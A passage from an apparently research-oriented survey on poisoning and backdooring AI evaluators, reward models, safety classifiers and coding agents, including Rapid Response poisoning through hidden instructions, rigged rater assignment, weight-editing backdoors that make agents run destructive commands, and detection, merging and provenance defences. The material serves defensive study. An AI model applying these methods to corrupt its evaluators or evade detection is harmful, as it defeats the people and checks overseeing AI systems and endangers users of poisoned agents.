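| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

DPO rewards a model for making one answer more probable relative to another, even if both remain improbable. A judge only has to compare the answers in front of it, so the 99% from the comparisons is arguably closer to what a poisoned judge would do than the 7% from the writing test. But the comparisons used pairs from training and the writing test used new questions, so some of the gap may come from memorised pairs rather than from the difference between judging and writing.

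### A safety classifier that learns from reported attacks

An attacker can sometimes get false labels into the data without permission to set labels. Some developers keep their safety classifiers up to date with a method called Rapid Response. When someone finds a new way to get harmful answers out of a chatbot, the developer gives the message to a language model, which writes variations on it. The developer labels all the variations unsafe and retrains the classifier on them. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic uses this method in its production safeguards.

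The pipeline's weakness is that it labels everything the variation-writing model produces as unsafe, whatever the text contains. Huang and colleagues hid instructions in the reported messages that made this model write harmless text instead, and the pipeline labelled that text unsafe. The attacker had only partial input access but still got false labels attached to text of their choosing.

Eighteen reported messages were enough to poison about 1% of a training set of 6,000 examples. In one test, the retrained classifier blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law, while an unpoisoned classifier blocked almost none. Another version of the attack taught the classifier to treat a chosen topic as a sign of safety. It then missed 87% of harmful requests that mentioned the topic, compared with 6% for an unpoisoned classifier.

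The team tested two defences. The first, a language model that screened incoming reports, missed 10.3% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that rate, an attacker would need to submit about 175 reports to get 18 through. The second defence worked better. It replaced the model that writes the variations with one trained to ignore hidden instructions, which cut the 98% to zero. But the team used fixed, handwritten instructions, and it expects an attacker who adapted them to the defence would do better.

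The developer could also label each variation individually, but the system exists because the current classifier fails to recognise new attacks. If that classifier did the labelling, it would mark many genuine examples as safe and discard them. A separate model or a person would have to check the variations, which would lose some of the speed that makes the method attractive.

### Honest ratings from hand-picked raters

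Every attack described so far involves a false label. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) asked in *Feedback Gerrymandering* whether someone could steer an evaluator just by deciding who rates what, even when every rater is honest.

Suppose five people could rate an answer. Two would sincerely call it unsafe and the other three would disagree, but the developer pays for only three ratings. If the person assigning the work picks the two who would call it unsafe and one of the others, the majority rating will be "unsafe". The assigner can do this across a whole dataset while giving each person the same amount of work and each item the same number of ratings, so counting ratings per person or per item won't expose the manipulation.

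Liu, Guo and Conitzer simulated this with existing ratings. The assigner used people's earlier ratings to predict how they would rate new items, but never saw the new ratings in advance. The team then trained a model on the average rating of each item and tested it on items left out of training. In one arrangement of a dataset on chatbot safety, steering towards "unsafe" raised the share of responses that the model flagged by 63 percentage points, compared with assignments made without looking at anyone's ratings. In the other three arrangements the rise was 5 to 9 points, and in one of those the margin of error included zero. On a dataset in which 48 people rated hazards in road videos, the team moved the model's scores about 3.5 points up or down on a 100-point scale.

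The effect depended on knowing which subjects each person rated harshly. When the assigner knew only how harshly each person rated overall, the gap between models steered up and models steered down fell from 7.0 points to about zero.

Someone who controls the assignments can steer an evaluator using only honest ratings, and by a lot in the worst case. The experiments don't establish that a rater could do the same by choosing which items to rate. A single honest rater can't decide who else rates an item and, with three ratings per item, can shift its average by at most a third of the rating scale. A group of raters who share an unusual view and pick their own items from an open queue could come closer to the assigner's level of control, but nobody appears to have tested that.

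Whether this counts as poisoning is debatable, because the labels are sincere and there is no trigger. The model learned from a skewed sample of opinions. Using a rule that ignored past ratings for half of the assignments cut the gap between the two steered models from 7.0 points to 2.8, without requiring extra ratings.

### More raters per item

The usual protection against a bad rater is to ask several people and take the majority. Suppose 5% of raters are malicious and always give the false label, and honest raters always agree with one another. With one rater per item, 5% of labels are corrupted. With three raters assigned at random, a false label needs at least two malicious votes, which happens with probability

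$$3(0.05)^2(0.95) + (0.05)^3 = 0.00725,$$

or about 0.7%. In a dataset of 100,000 items, the number of false labels falls from 5,000 to 725, for three times the money.

That is a large improvement, but 0.7% is still more than the 0.5% that broke Rando and Tramèr's reward models. Five raters per item would bring it down to about 0.1%. But the calculation assumes that the malicious raters want the same false labels, and two attackers with unrelated aims would rarely help each other.

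The arithmetic depends on chance deciding who meets whom. If malicious raters know each other and can pick their items, they can make sure that they meet. With 100,000 items and three raters each, there are 300,000 votes, of which the 5% hold 15,000. They need two votes to win an item, so they can win 7,500 items, or 7.5% of the dataset. Asking three people has then made things worse than asking one. In general, if a share $f$ of raters collude and each item gets an odd number $n$ of ratings, they can corrupt up to

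$$\frac{fn}{(n+1)/2} = \frac{2fn}{n+1}$$

of the labels.

| Raters per item | False labels, random assignment | False labels, colluders pick their items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 7.5% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 8.3% |

The protection from redundancy therefore depends on how the developer assigns items to raters, and the developer has to keep raters from choosing or swapping items.

A majority vote is also easier to corrupt when honest raters disagree. Suppose each honest rater independently picks the better answer 75% of the time. Three honest raters then get an item wrong about 16% of the time. If one of the three is malicious and always picks the worse answer, the majority is wrong whenever at least one of the other two errs, which happens about 44% of the time.

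A majority vote also doesn't remove a trigger that a malicious annotator wrote into the prompt, even if two honest colleagues outvote the false label. Once the label is corrected, the annotator is left with the much weaker attack available to a website owner.

### Limits, audits and robust training

Wu and colleagues recommend spreading the work over many people. Only 70 annotators had labelled the collection from which they took their safety data. If all 70 did equal work, four malicious annotators could corrupt nearly 6% of the collection, and even one could corrupt 1.4%, almost three times the 0.5% poison rate that broke Rando and Tramèr's reward models. With 1,000 annotators, an attacker would need five to reach 0.5%. Limiting how much each account can label only helps if the accounts belong to different people, and one person can more easily join a large anonymous workforce several times.

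Audits catch careless raters more easily than malicious ones. A common check is to include questions with known answers. A rater who clicks at random will fail many of them, but one who rates honestly except when a trigger appears will pass.

Re-rating a sample of each person's work is more thorough, though honest disagreement gets in the way here as well. Suppose an auditor disagrees with honest raters on 25% of items, and a malicious rater falsifies 5% of their labels. The auditor will disagree with that rater on

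$$0.95 \times 25\% + 0.05 \times 75\% = 27.5\%$$

of items. Distinguishing 27.5% from 25% with any confidence takes about 1,200 re-rated items for that one person. An auditor would do better to look at what the disagreements have in common, since the false labels should cluster around some word, topic or company, but that is much easier with a guess about what to look for.

Automatic filters have worked poorly. Wu and colleagues tried removing statistical outliers, removing the examples with the highest loss, and adding random noise to the training labels. None of these significantly affected the attack on the language-model data. Noise helped most with product recommendations, where it cut the success rate of a 10% attack from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion.

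The toy reward model shows why filtering by loss can backfire. Once the model has learned the trigger, the malicious label has a loss of 0.13, the same as an honest one, while the careless rater's mistake still has a loss of 2.13. A filter that removes high-loss labels would therefore remove the mistake and keep the malicious label. In their main experiments, which used example answers rather than preferences, Wu, Hong and colleagues found that the poisoned examples had lower losses after training than nearly all of the clean ones. They suggest that looking for suspiciously low losses might work better.

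Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to find the false labels. They ask which labels would do the most damage if they were false, and drop those pairs whether or not anyone tampered with them. This relies on a convenient fact about the loss. In the toy table, the untriggered pair pushes the quality weight by +0.12 with the true label and by −0.88 with the false one, a difference of exactly 1. The difference would be 1 at any point in training, because it depends only on how far apart the two answers are. For DPO on a simple class of models with fixed features, the impact of flipping pair $i$ is likewise

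$$s_i = \beta \, \|v_i\|,$$

where $v_i$ is the difference between the two answers' features and $\beta$ is a constant set by the developer. The developer can calculate every $s_i$ before training, and an attacker can't change it by flipping labels.

If the developer expects at most $K$ flips among $N$ pairs, the method removes the $K$ pairs with the largest impacts. Let $\delta$ be the largest impact that remains. Whichever pairs the attacker chose, the training step then differs from the step on the full clean dataset by at most

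$$\frac{K\delta + \sum_{j=1}^{K} s_{(j)}}{N} + \frac{K\delta}{N-K},$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th largest impact. The first term is the most that the developer can lose by discarding good data, and the second is the damage from flips that survive.

This guarantee is weak because even without any defence, $K$ flips can change the step by at most $\sum s_{(j)}/N$, which is already smaller than the bound. Trimming helps only if the discarded pairs resemble the rest closely enough that removing them changes the step much less than the bound allows. Yang and colleagues state that their theorem does not rank defences, and in their experiments trimming helped most when the attacker had concentrated on high-impact pairs. They also tested giving those pairs less weight instead of removing them. Their theory covers flipped labels but not triggers that an annotator writes into the text, and they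 have run only preliminary tests on small models outside the simple class.

Developers can also limit how far a corrupted evaluator's influence spreads. Baumgärtner and colleagues found that poisoned preference pairs were too hard to detect for filtering to work, but that the attack weakened when the developer trained the reward model and fine-tuned the chatbot on separate data. This separation protects the chatbot, but the reward model still learns from every false label in its own share of the data.

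## Weight poisoning: supplying or altering the model itself

An annotator has to get false labels past the developer's checks, and clean data can then weaken their effect in a training run that the annotator doesn't control. An attacker who supplies the judge itself avoids both obstacles. The developer downloads the weights, tests the model on some ordinary answers, sees sensible scores and starts using it.

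### Four attacks with one name

Writers use "weight poisoning" for at least four kinds of attack. An attacker can train a judge on poisoned data and publish the finished model. They can publish only an adapter, which the victim attaches to a base model obtained elsewhere. They can take an existing model and edit some of its weights directly, with little or no training. Or they can alter the model from inside the developer, either by working there or by stealing the account of someone who does. The full-access experiment by Tong and colleagues tested only training on poisoned data.

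| Attack | What the attacker controls | Could control of the data alone do the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on poisoned data, then publishing | The data, the training settings and the choice of which version to release | Often, if the developer trains on enough of the poison |
| Publishing an adapter | The same, for a small file of extra weights | Yes, if the poison gets into the data that someone else uses to train an adapter |
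| Editing weights directly | Individual weights | It might produce similar behaviour, but not a chosen edit |
| Sabotage by an insider | Whatever the insider's account can reach | Only if the insider tampers with data, and not if they change the weights after the last test |

Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor using only pretraining text, and it survived later training on clean data. They assumed that the attacker didn't know how the developer would format conversations, so they wrote the planted text as mock conversations in 32 formats other than the real one.

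A publisher's main advantage over a data poisoner is being able to train twenty judges, test them all and release the one whose backdoor is hardest to detect. The data poisoner has to accept whatever the developer's single training run produces. This advantage matters a lot when results vary as much as they did for Tong and colleagues, whose full-access judges ranged from 25% to 45% in clean accuracy depending on the trigger.

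The person who uploads a poisoned model may not be the attacker. According to *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026), poisoned adapters spread as people combine them with other models and upload the results. A developer could get a poisoned judge from someone who unknowingly used a poisoned adapter.

### Surviving the victim's own training

People often fine-tune a downloaded model before using it, but a backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data if the attacker prepares for it. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) trained the poisoned weights so that the backdoor would conflict as little as possible with the fine-tuning they expected the victim to do. After that fine-tuning, their trigger words still worked very well in sentiment and toxicity classifiers, and less well in a spam filter. A toxicity classifier does the job of a guardrail model, so evaluators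 were among the earliest targets of this kind of attack.

Four years later, *BadEdit* poisoned a language model without ordinary training. It adapted existing methods for correcting a fact in a model by changing a small set of weights, and used them to link a trigger to an output. This took only 15 examples. Outsiders have also tried distributing an altered model. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open model to state one particular falsehood and uploaded it to Hugging Face, and that the model still performed normally on standard benchmarks.

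### Microsoft's attacks on agents

In November 2026, a post on Microsoft's security blog, *Trained to betray* by Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Microsoft researchers also published two papers that month reporting experiments, one on training with poisoned data and one on editing the model directly.

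In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who fine-tunes a coding agent and publishes it. They started from two small open-weight models and about 2,400 solved coding tasks. In the poisoned examples, a keyword in a tool's output was followed by a harmful command, such as one that deletes the user's files. They paired each poisoned example with a matching one that had neither the keyword nor the command, which taught the model to react to the keyword rather than its context.

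The attack needed a lot of poison to work on unfamiliar code. At poison rates up to 10%, the agents never carried out the harmful command on code repositories unlike those in training. At 25% they did so in 33% to 63% of trials, and at 50% in 84% to 95%. These rates count poisoned examples relative to the clean ones. With the twins included, a rate of 50% means that poison makes up

$$\frac{0.5}{1 + 0.5 + 0.5} = 25\%$$

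of the final training set. A quarter of the data is no obstacle for someone who owns the whole process, but few annotators could supply it. On the other hand, it comes to only about 1,200 examples, close to the 1,000 that Tong and colleagues needed at their 1% rate. Syros and colleagues did not vary the amount of clean data, so it's unclear whether an outsider would have to match the share or only the count.

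Poisoning also made the agents worse at their ordinary work. The team therefore added a short round of reinforcement learning on clean tasks, which is something only the person running the training can do:

| Model | Measure | Clean model | After poisoning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0% | 24.1% | 35.6% |
| 4 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified | 42.9% | 38.1% | 40.9% |
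| 4 billion parameters | Attack success | – | 94.8% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion parameters | TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9% | 35.8% | 36.5% |
| 9 billion parameters | SWE-bench Verified | 54.3% | 47.4% | 47.3% |
| 9 billion parameters | Attack success | – | 84.1% | 83.8% |

Syros and colleagues stress that a poisoned model can outperform the clean one, which would give people a reason to download it. That happened in one of these four comparisons. Much of the remaining loss came from tasks that ran out of time. More worrying, training on clean data barely weakened the backdoor.

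The attack depended on poisoned examples in which the agent's written reasoning mentioned the trigger. Without that reasoning, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1.0% for the smaller model and zero for the larger. Defenders who read the agent's reasoning therefore have a fair chance of noticing the backdoor. If a judge writes feedback before its score, that feedback might similarly reveal a backdoor, though Tong and colleagues planted backdoors in such judges without altering the feedback.

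Zeng and colleagues edited weights directly. They worked on the last feed-forward layer of a model, whose output is a sum over its neurons,

$$\sum_n a_n(h)\, w_n,$$

where $h$ is the model's internal state, $a_n(h)$ is how active neuron $n$ is in that state, and $w_n$ is the fixed vector that the neuron adds when active. Some neurons are dormant, which means that removing them hardly changes the model's predictions. The team rewrote a few of these so that they stayed nearly silent on ordinary text and pushed the model towards a chosen command when a trigger appeared. Each neuron supplied about one token of the command.

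After the team edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in an 8-billion-parameter agent, the agent produced the command in 98.8% of triggered test cases and in none of the untriggered ones. The team needed 23 example sessions to fit the edit. They describe a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, as equally vulnerable, but their main results show a success rate of 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. An AI agent, Claude Code running Opus 4.5, came up with the idea of chaining dormant neurons in February 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reports that Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

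Both teams attacked agents, not evaluators. A verdict is much shorter than a command, so there is no obvious reason either method would fail on a judge. But an agent does its damage with a single command, while a poisoned judge has to favour the attacker's candidate repeatedly, across whatever questions the tester chooses, and neither team measured that kind of consistency.

### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

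Zeng and colleagues also had AI agents build a detector for their edits, and it caught most of them. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no detector can catch every backdoor for some kinds of model.

Suppose honest training produces a classifier $h$, while the attacker's procedure produces a backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change an input so that $\tilde h$ returns the label they want. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test $A$ satisfies

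$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1] - \Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big| \le \varepsilon(n),$$

where $n$ sets the length of the key, and $\varepsilon(n)$ shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. In other words, no practical test does noticeably better than guessing which of the two classifiers it has.

The proven results depend on how much of the model the tester can see. If the tester can only submit inputs and read the labels, an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor into any classifier, provided that secure digital signatures exist. The backdoored model checks whether the input carries a hidden signature. Nobody can forge a signature without the key, so the tester can't find an input on which the backdoored model and the original disagree.

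The result is much narrower if the tester can also read the weights. The main theorem concerns random Fourier features, a simple method that passes inputs through randomly chosen waves and trains only the final layer. The attacker tampers with the random choices and then trains the model as usual. If the continuous learning with errors problem is computationally hard, no efficient test can detect the tampering, even with access to the weights and the training data. A similar result holds for a simple network with one hidden layer, under a different hardness assumption.

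These white-box results are far from covering a language-model judge. The black-box theorem applies in principle, since a judge that answers "safe" or "unsafe" is a classifier. But it does not guarantee that the backdoor stays hidden when someone can inspect the weights, and that person might notice the mechanism that checks signatures. The theorem also concerns backdoors that an expert designs to be undetectable. Most experiments use rare-word backdoors that are not designed this way, and a defender may well find them.

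### Comparing weights and scanning them

Someone who has a suspect judge but not its training data can compare its weights with an earlier copy, scan the weights for oddities, search for the trigger, watch the model's internal activity, or change the model in the hope of breaking the backdoor.

Comparing a model's weights with a trusted original, if one exists, is a good way to detect direct edits. Zeng and colleagues point out that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while their attack changes a few weight vectors by a lot. Someone who downloads a copy of a well-known judge can compare it with the publisher's release to see whether anything has changed. Comparing a judge with its base model is less informative, because training on poisoned data also changes weights broadly. A judge like those of Tong and colleagues would probably look like any other fine-tuned model.

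The detector that Zeng and colleagues describe flagged 91.4% of edited checkpoints and 9.7% of clean ones without an original to compare them against. It is useful as a first check, but the false alarms matter if backdoors are rare. Suppose a site hosts 100,000 models and 100 of them contain such an edit. The detector would flag about 91 of the edited models and about 9,690 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. An attacker who studied the detector could presumably evade it more often.

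The US intelligence research programme that Reese and colleagues reviewed studied such methods for several years. Statistical scans of the weights were fast and worked best on small models when other models were available for comparison. They were much weaker on large models, where ordinary variation hides the traces of a backdoor. Trigger inversion, which works backwards from an unwanted output to an input that causes it, was slower but arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions. Detectors that worked on one type of model often failed on another, and Reese and colleagues describe detection in large language models as an unsolved problem.

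They also found "natural Trojans", which are shortcuts that a model picks up from ordinary data. A word that reliably raises a judge's score might be one. It would be a real flaw that an attacker could exploit, but it wouldn't be evidence that anyone had tampered with the judge.

### Searching for the trigger

Tong and colleagues consider trigger inversion inapplicable to judges because a generative model can produce so many different outputs. This seems too pessimistic, because although a judge may also write feedback, its verdict is usually one of five scores or two labels, and the person searching for a trigger already knows which verdict an attacker would want.

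*ToxScreen* tested this kind of search. It released about 800 poisoned models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, some of them trained to label messages safe or unsafe. The defender could read the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean copy of the model. For the safe/unsafe classifiers, the strongest backdoor at each model size made 70% to 100% of harmful messages pass as safe when the trigger was present, except in one 8-billion-parameter model, where the figure was 15%.

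The simplest method worked best. The team tried about 24,000 random tokens, one at a time, on about 150 prompts each, and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the unwanted behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. Three more elaborate methods, which used the model's gradients to search for a trigger, never found it and instead kept finding text that would also have misled an unpoisoned model.

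The 14 successes overstate how well the method works, because the team included the real trigger in the list of candidates and inserted every candidate where the trigger belonged. A real defender would have to try the whole vocabulary in several positions, which would take millions of model runs, and would still miss a trigger that was a phrase of several words or a writing style. Some of the successes are also weak evidence. In one 4-billion-parameter safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens changed "unsafe" to "safe", so the defender could learn nothing from the trigger ranking first. But the defender could still see, without knowing the trigger, that a classifier almost any random token can defeat is unfit for use.

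*ToxScreen* measured how strongly each candidate string weakened the link between the model's weights and its normal refusal, to separate planted triggers from the many other strings that cause bad behaviour. Planted triggers weakened the link more than most of the other strings did. The paper sets the cutoff at 0.70 in its description of the method but uses 0.80 in its results, so a defender would have to determine the right cutoff for a new model.

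They also noticed that the scores of poisoned and clean models on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, could differ by up to 10 points. That comparison requires a clean model trained in the same way, which the defender they assume doesn't have.

### Looking inside a poisoned reward model

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) is one of the few detection studies to use a poisoned evaluator. The evaluator was a 7-billion-parameter reward model from Rando and Tramèr's work, with 10% of its training data poisoned. The study examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

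The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise pairs of answers whose ranking the trigger had reversed. On Anthropic's harmlessness data, it was right 92.7% of the time when it used the autoencoder's features and 54.3% when it used the raw activity, which is little better than guessing. The gap was smaller on TruthfulQA, where the figures were 99.3% and 88.7%.

They then tried to repair the verdicts without retraining the reward model. Turning down the features that the trigger had made too active restored the right preference in 95.1% of the reversed pairs from the harmlessness data. Among untriggered pairs that the model had ranked correctly, 95.6% stayed correct. A learned correction to the final score fixed only 21.3% of the reversed pairs from the same data, but 91.5% of those from TruthfulQA.

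Both the detector and the repairs rely on training examples that contain the trigger, so they don't help someone who doesn't know what the trigger is. A developer who has found the trigger by some other means, but can't practically replace the reward model, could use them to limit the damage.

### Merging a suspect judge with another one

Tong and colleagues recommend model merging, which combines two models by averaging their weights. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the weights of two judges fine-tuned from the same base model, the merged judge has

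$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \alpha\,\theta_A + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_B,$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$ for an equal mix. Merging takes almost no computing, and developers already use it to combine a judge that gives scores with one that compares answers.

Averaging a poisoned judge's weights with a clean judge's can help, as an example with only two weights shows. Let the first weight be the reward for a good answer and the second the reward for a trigger. A poisoned judge has $\theta_A = (2, 3)$, so a poor answer with the trigger scores 3 and beats a good answer without it, which scores 2. A clean judge has $\theta_B = (2, 0)$. Their average is $(2, 1.5)$, so the good answer now wins by 2 to 1.5.

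The trigger still adds 1.5 points, so merging has weakened the backdoor without removing it. If the trigger had added 6 points in the poisoned judge, it would add 3 in the merged one, and the attacker would still win. If both judges had the weights $(2, 3)$, averaging them would change nothing.

That last case matters because Tong and colleagues merged two poisoned judges, while their explanation of why merging works relies on research in which only one model had a backdoor. Real models have billions of weights, and the backdoors in the scoring judge and the pairwise judge may lie in different ones. If so, averaging would dilute both. The team didn't test this or report merging a poisoned judge with a clean one, which should be easier to get right.

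### How the repairs performed

Tong and colleagues compared merging with two other repairs on judges that give single scores. One fine-tuned the poisoned judge further on clean data. The other left the weights unchanged and put five worked examples, with reasons, in the judge's prompt. All the tests used the rare-word trigger.

| Access | Measure | No defence | Worked examples | Continued fine-tuning | Merging |
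|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Share of fives | 1.25% | 12.5% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Minimal | Average score | 2.33 | 3.24 | 2.46 | 2.38 |
| Minimal | Clean accuracy | 55.0% | 41.3% | 41.2% | 35.0% |
| Partial | Share of fives | 25.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Partial | Average score | 2.96 | 1.59 | 1.49 | 1.60 |
| Partial | Clean accuracy | 46.2% | 50.0% | 36.2% | 42.5% |
| Full | Share of fives | 93.8% | 75.0% | 6.25% | 0% |
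| Full | Average score | 4.90 | 4.65 | 2.79 | 1.62 |
| Full | Clean accuracy | 45.0% | 25.0% | 35.0% | 53.8% |

Merging worked best against the strongest attack. Under full access, it cut the share of fives from 93.8% to zero and lowered the average score to 1.62, close to the unpoisoned judge's 1.51. With only 80 answers, the true share of fives could be as high as nearly 4%, but the improvement is clear.

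Continued fine-tuning reduced the share of fives almost as well, to 6.25%, but the average score was still 2.79, so the attacker's answers kept more than a third of their unearned gain. The method also needs scored examples that the developer can trust.

None of the repairs helped against the minimal attack, which had raised the average score by about a point. Merging did not change the average, while clean accuracy fell from 55.0% to 35.0%. Worked examples raised the average further, to 3.24.

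The results for pairwise judges are much less favourable, and Tong and colleagues put them in an appendix. They tested merging and worked examples:

| Access | Defence | Attacker preferred, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Worked examples | 31.2% → 32.5% | 65.0% → 82.5% |
| Minimal | Merging | 31.2% → 46.2% | 65.0% → 68.8% |
| Partial | Worked examples | 25.0% → 27.5% | 43.8% → 73.8% |
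| Partial | Merging | 25.0% → 12.5% | 43.8% → 68.8% |
| Full | Worked examples | 95.0% → 93.8% | 53.8% → 85.0% |
| Full | Merging | 95.0% → 58.8% | 53.8% → 56.2% |

Under full access, the merged judge still preferred the attacker's answer 58.8% of the time, compared with 22.5% for the unpoisoned judge. Under minimal access, merging raised the attacker's success from 31.2% to 46.2%. The abstract's claim that merging reduces the attacker's success to near zero therefore holds only for single scores.

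The effect of the worked examples should worry a developer most. Under full access, they raised the poisoned judge's clean accuracy from 53.8% to 85.0%, higher than the unpoisoned judge's, but left the backdoor intact. A routine test might have exposed the judge as a bad one before the examples were added, but the judge would pass that test afterwards.

Other researchers have designed backdoors to survive merging, BadMerging being one example, so averaging may not stop an attacker who expects it.

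Removing parts of a network is no more dependable. *ToxScreen* reports that removing half of the attention heads from models backdoored to comply with harmful requests cut the attack's success rate from about 21% to 10%, but the models also lost about a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge. For a backdoor that made answers negative in tone, removing 90% of the weights or components lowered general knowledge scores to the level of guessing, while the attack's success rate rose to between 61% and 81%.

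Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites work by Anthropic in which a range of further safety training methods also failed to remove backdoors. Continued fine-tuning may have worked better for Tong and colleagues because it retrained the judge on the task the attacker had corrupted. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model, and that some weakness may remain after any repair.

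### Checking the answers instead of the judge

A tester could look for triggers in the answers the judge scores, without changing the judge. Tong and colleagues tried three detectors on judges poisoned with full access. ONION flags words whose removal makes a text much more predictable to a small language model. BKI looks for words that cause abrupt changes in the judge's internal activity. The third detector uses a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, to check whether the judge's feedback fits its score.

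| Trigger | ONION, triggered / clean answers flagged | BKI, triggered / clean answers flagged | Feedback check, triggered / clean answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 93.8% / 82.5% | 0% / 20.0% | 26.3% / 77.5% |
| Style | 81.3% / 81.3% | 0% / 20.0% | 66.3% / 77.5% |
| Syntax | 78.8% / 81.3% | 52.5% / 20.0% | 42.5% / 77.5% |

ONION caught nearly all the rare words but also flagged about four in five clean answers, so discarding every flagged answer would leave a developer with few to judge. A stricter threshold might help, but Tong and colleagues report results for only one. BKI had fewer false alarms but found only the syntax trigger.

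The feedback check did worse than chance on all three triggers, possibly because its published prompt contradicts itself. The instructions are to answer "yes" when the feedback contradicts the score, but in the worked examples the answer is "yes" when the two agree and "no" when they conflict. If the larger model followed the examples while the team counted "yes" as an alarm, the results are inverted. Reversed, the check would catch 73.8% of the rare-word cases with false alarms on 22.5% of clean answers, making it the best of the three detectors for that trigger. This explanation is only a guess, but the check is worth testing again because the attack changed the scores and not the feedback, so a defender would expect the two to conflict.

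### Signatures and records of origin

Developers can prevent some of these attacks by controlling where their models come from. A publisher can compute a hash of the model file and sign it with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file is the one the publisher signed. This protects against a tampered copy on a download site and against someone who breaks into a company's storage after the model is signed.

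A signature shows nothing about how the model behaves. It will still be valid if the publisher trained the judge on poisoned data or an insider edited the weights before the signing. Similarly, *Model-as-a-Trojan* explains that safer file formats and scanning services stop code that runs when a model loads, but can't reveal behaviour the model has learned.

A provenance record lists the base model, the datasets and everyone who changed the weights. Zeng and colleagues want download sites to show this record and any audit results before people download a model. A buyer can use it to find out whom to ask and which original to compare with. Pogorelec quotes Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, as saying that provenance matters because reliable detection requires a comparison with the original, unmodified weights. But the record is reliable only if the people who fill it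 in are honest, and it can't list an annotator's false labels or a planted web page that the developer never noticed.

Replacing a small judge may be easier than repairing it. If training takes about five hours, as it did for Tong and colleagues, a developer who has a base model and scored examples they trust could train a new judge in the time it takes to search the old one for a trigger.

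## Does more access make an attack more severe?

In the main experiment by Tong and colleagues, attacks on average succeeded more often as the attacker gained permissions, and the team describes its three levels as an escalation from weak to strong. A developer deciding which attackers to guard against could easily read the levels as a ranking of danger. That reading depends on four premises:

1. An attacker with more permissions can copy one with fewer, so with the same budget their best attack is at least as strong.
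2. Each added permission strengthens the link that the judge learns between the trigger and the score.
3. In experiments, attacks succeed more often as access rises.
4. The attacks that succeed most often are the most dangerous.

### Copying a weaker attacker

Suppose two attackers can each alter $k$ examples in the same training set, one with minimal access and the other with full access. The full-access attacker can leave every label alone and pick examples by drawing lots, so they can carry out any attack that the other can. Let $M$ and $F$ be the sets of attacks open to the two attackers, and $s(a)$ the expected success rate of attack $a$. Since $F$ contains everything in $M$,

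$$\max_{a \in M} s(a) \le \max_{a \in F} s(a).$$

The inequality compares the best attacks at each access level, whereas an experiment compares only the attacks that somebody tried. When the attacker was raising their own score, the style trigger worked better under partial access than under full access. This doesn't refute the inequality, because an attacker with full access could have copied the partial-access attack and expected the same result. Either the full-access method suited that trigger badly or the difference is due to chance.

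The inequality also predicts little about real attackers, who don't know which attack is best and may choose a worse one when they have more options. When Rando and Tramèr poisoned the most harmful conversations instead of random ones, their attack became weaker at the lowest poison rate.

An extra power sometimes gives an attacker no advantage. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) compares attackers who see the training sample before corrupting it with attackers who must choose their corruption beforehand. Seeing the sample never makes an attacker weaker, and it can help enormously. For example, suppose an algorithm tosses a coin many times and answers yes if the number of heads is divisible by 100. An attacker who can only bias the coin slightly hardly changes the chance of a yes, but one who sees the tosses can dictate the answer by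 changing a few of them.

However, the team proved that when attackers can only add examples, a developer can cancel the advantage of seeing the data by collecting a larger dataset and training on a random part of it. An attack tailored to the whole dataset then no longer fits the part used in training. The training data is still poisoned, since a random half of the dataset contains about half of the poisoned examples.

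The copying argument also assumes that both attackers can alter the same number of examples in the same training data. A website owner's text enters pretraining, while the full-access attacker in the BadJudge experiments alters fine-tuning data. Someone with every permission over a judge's fine-tuning data still can't put text into the pretraining data of its base model, so they can't copy the website owner. The website owner may not even be the weaker attacker in pretraining, because a web page can include a verdict as well as the text being judged. The inequality also doesn't apply if the attacker with fewer permissions can alter more examples.

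### Counting the false labels

The premise about the trigger is plausible because false labels teach a judge to rely on the trigger, while correct labels mostly don't. Label access lets the attacker create false labels, and choosing the subset lets them create more with the same budget.

It is easy to work out how many false labels subset choice adds. If a share $t$ of all examples already has the target score, altering $k$ random examples produces $k(1-t)$ false labels, while altering $k$ chosen ones produces $k$. Subset choice therefore multiplies the number of false labels by

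$$\frac{1}{1-t}.$$

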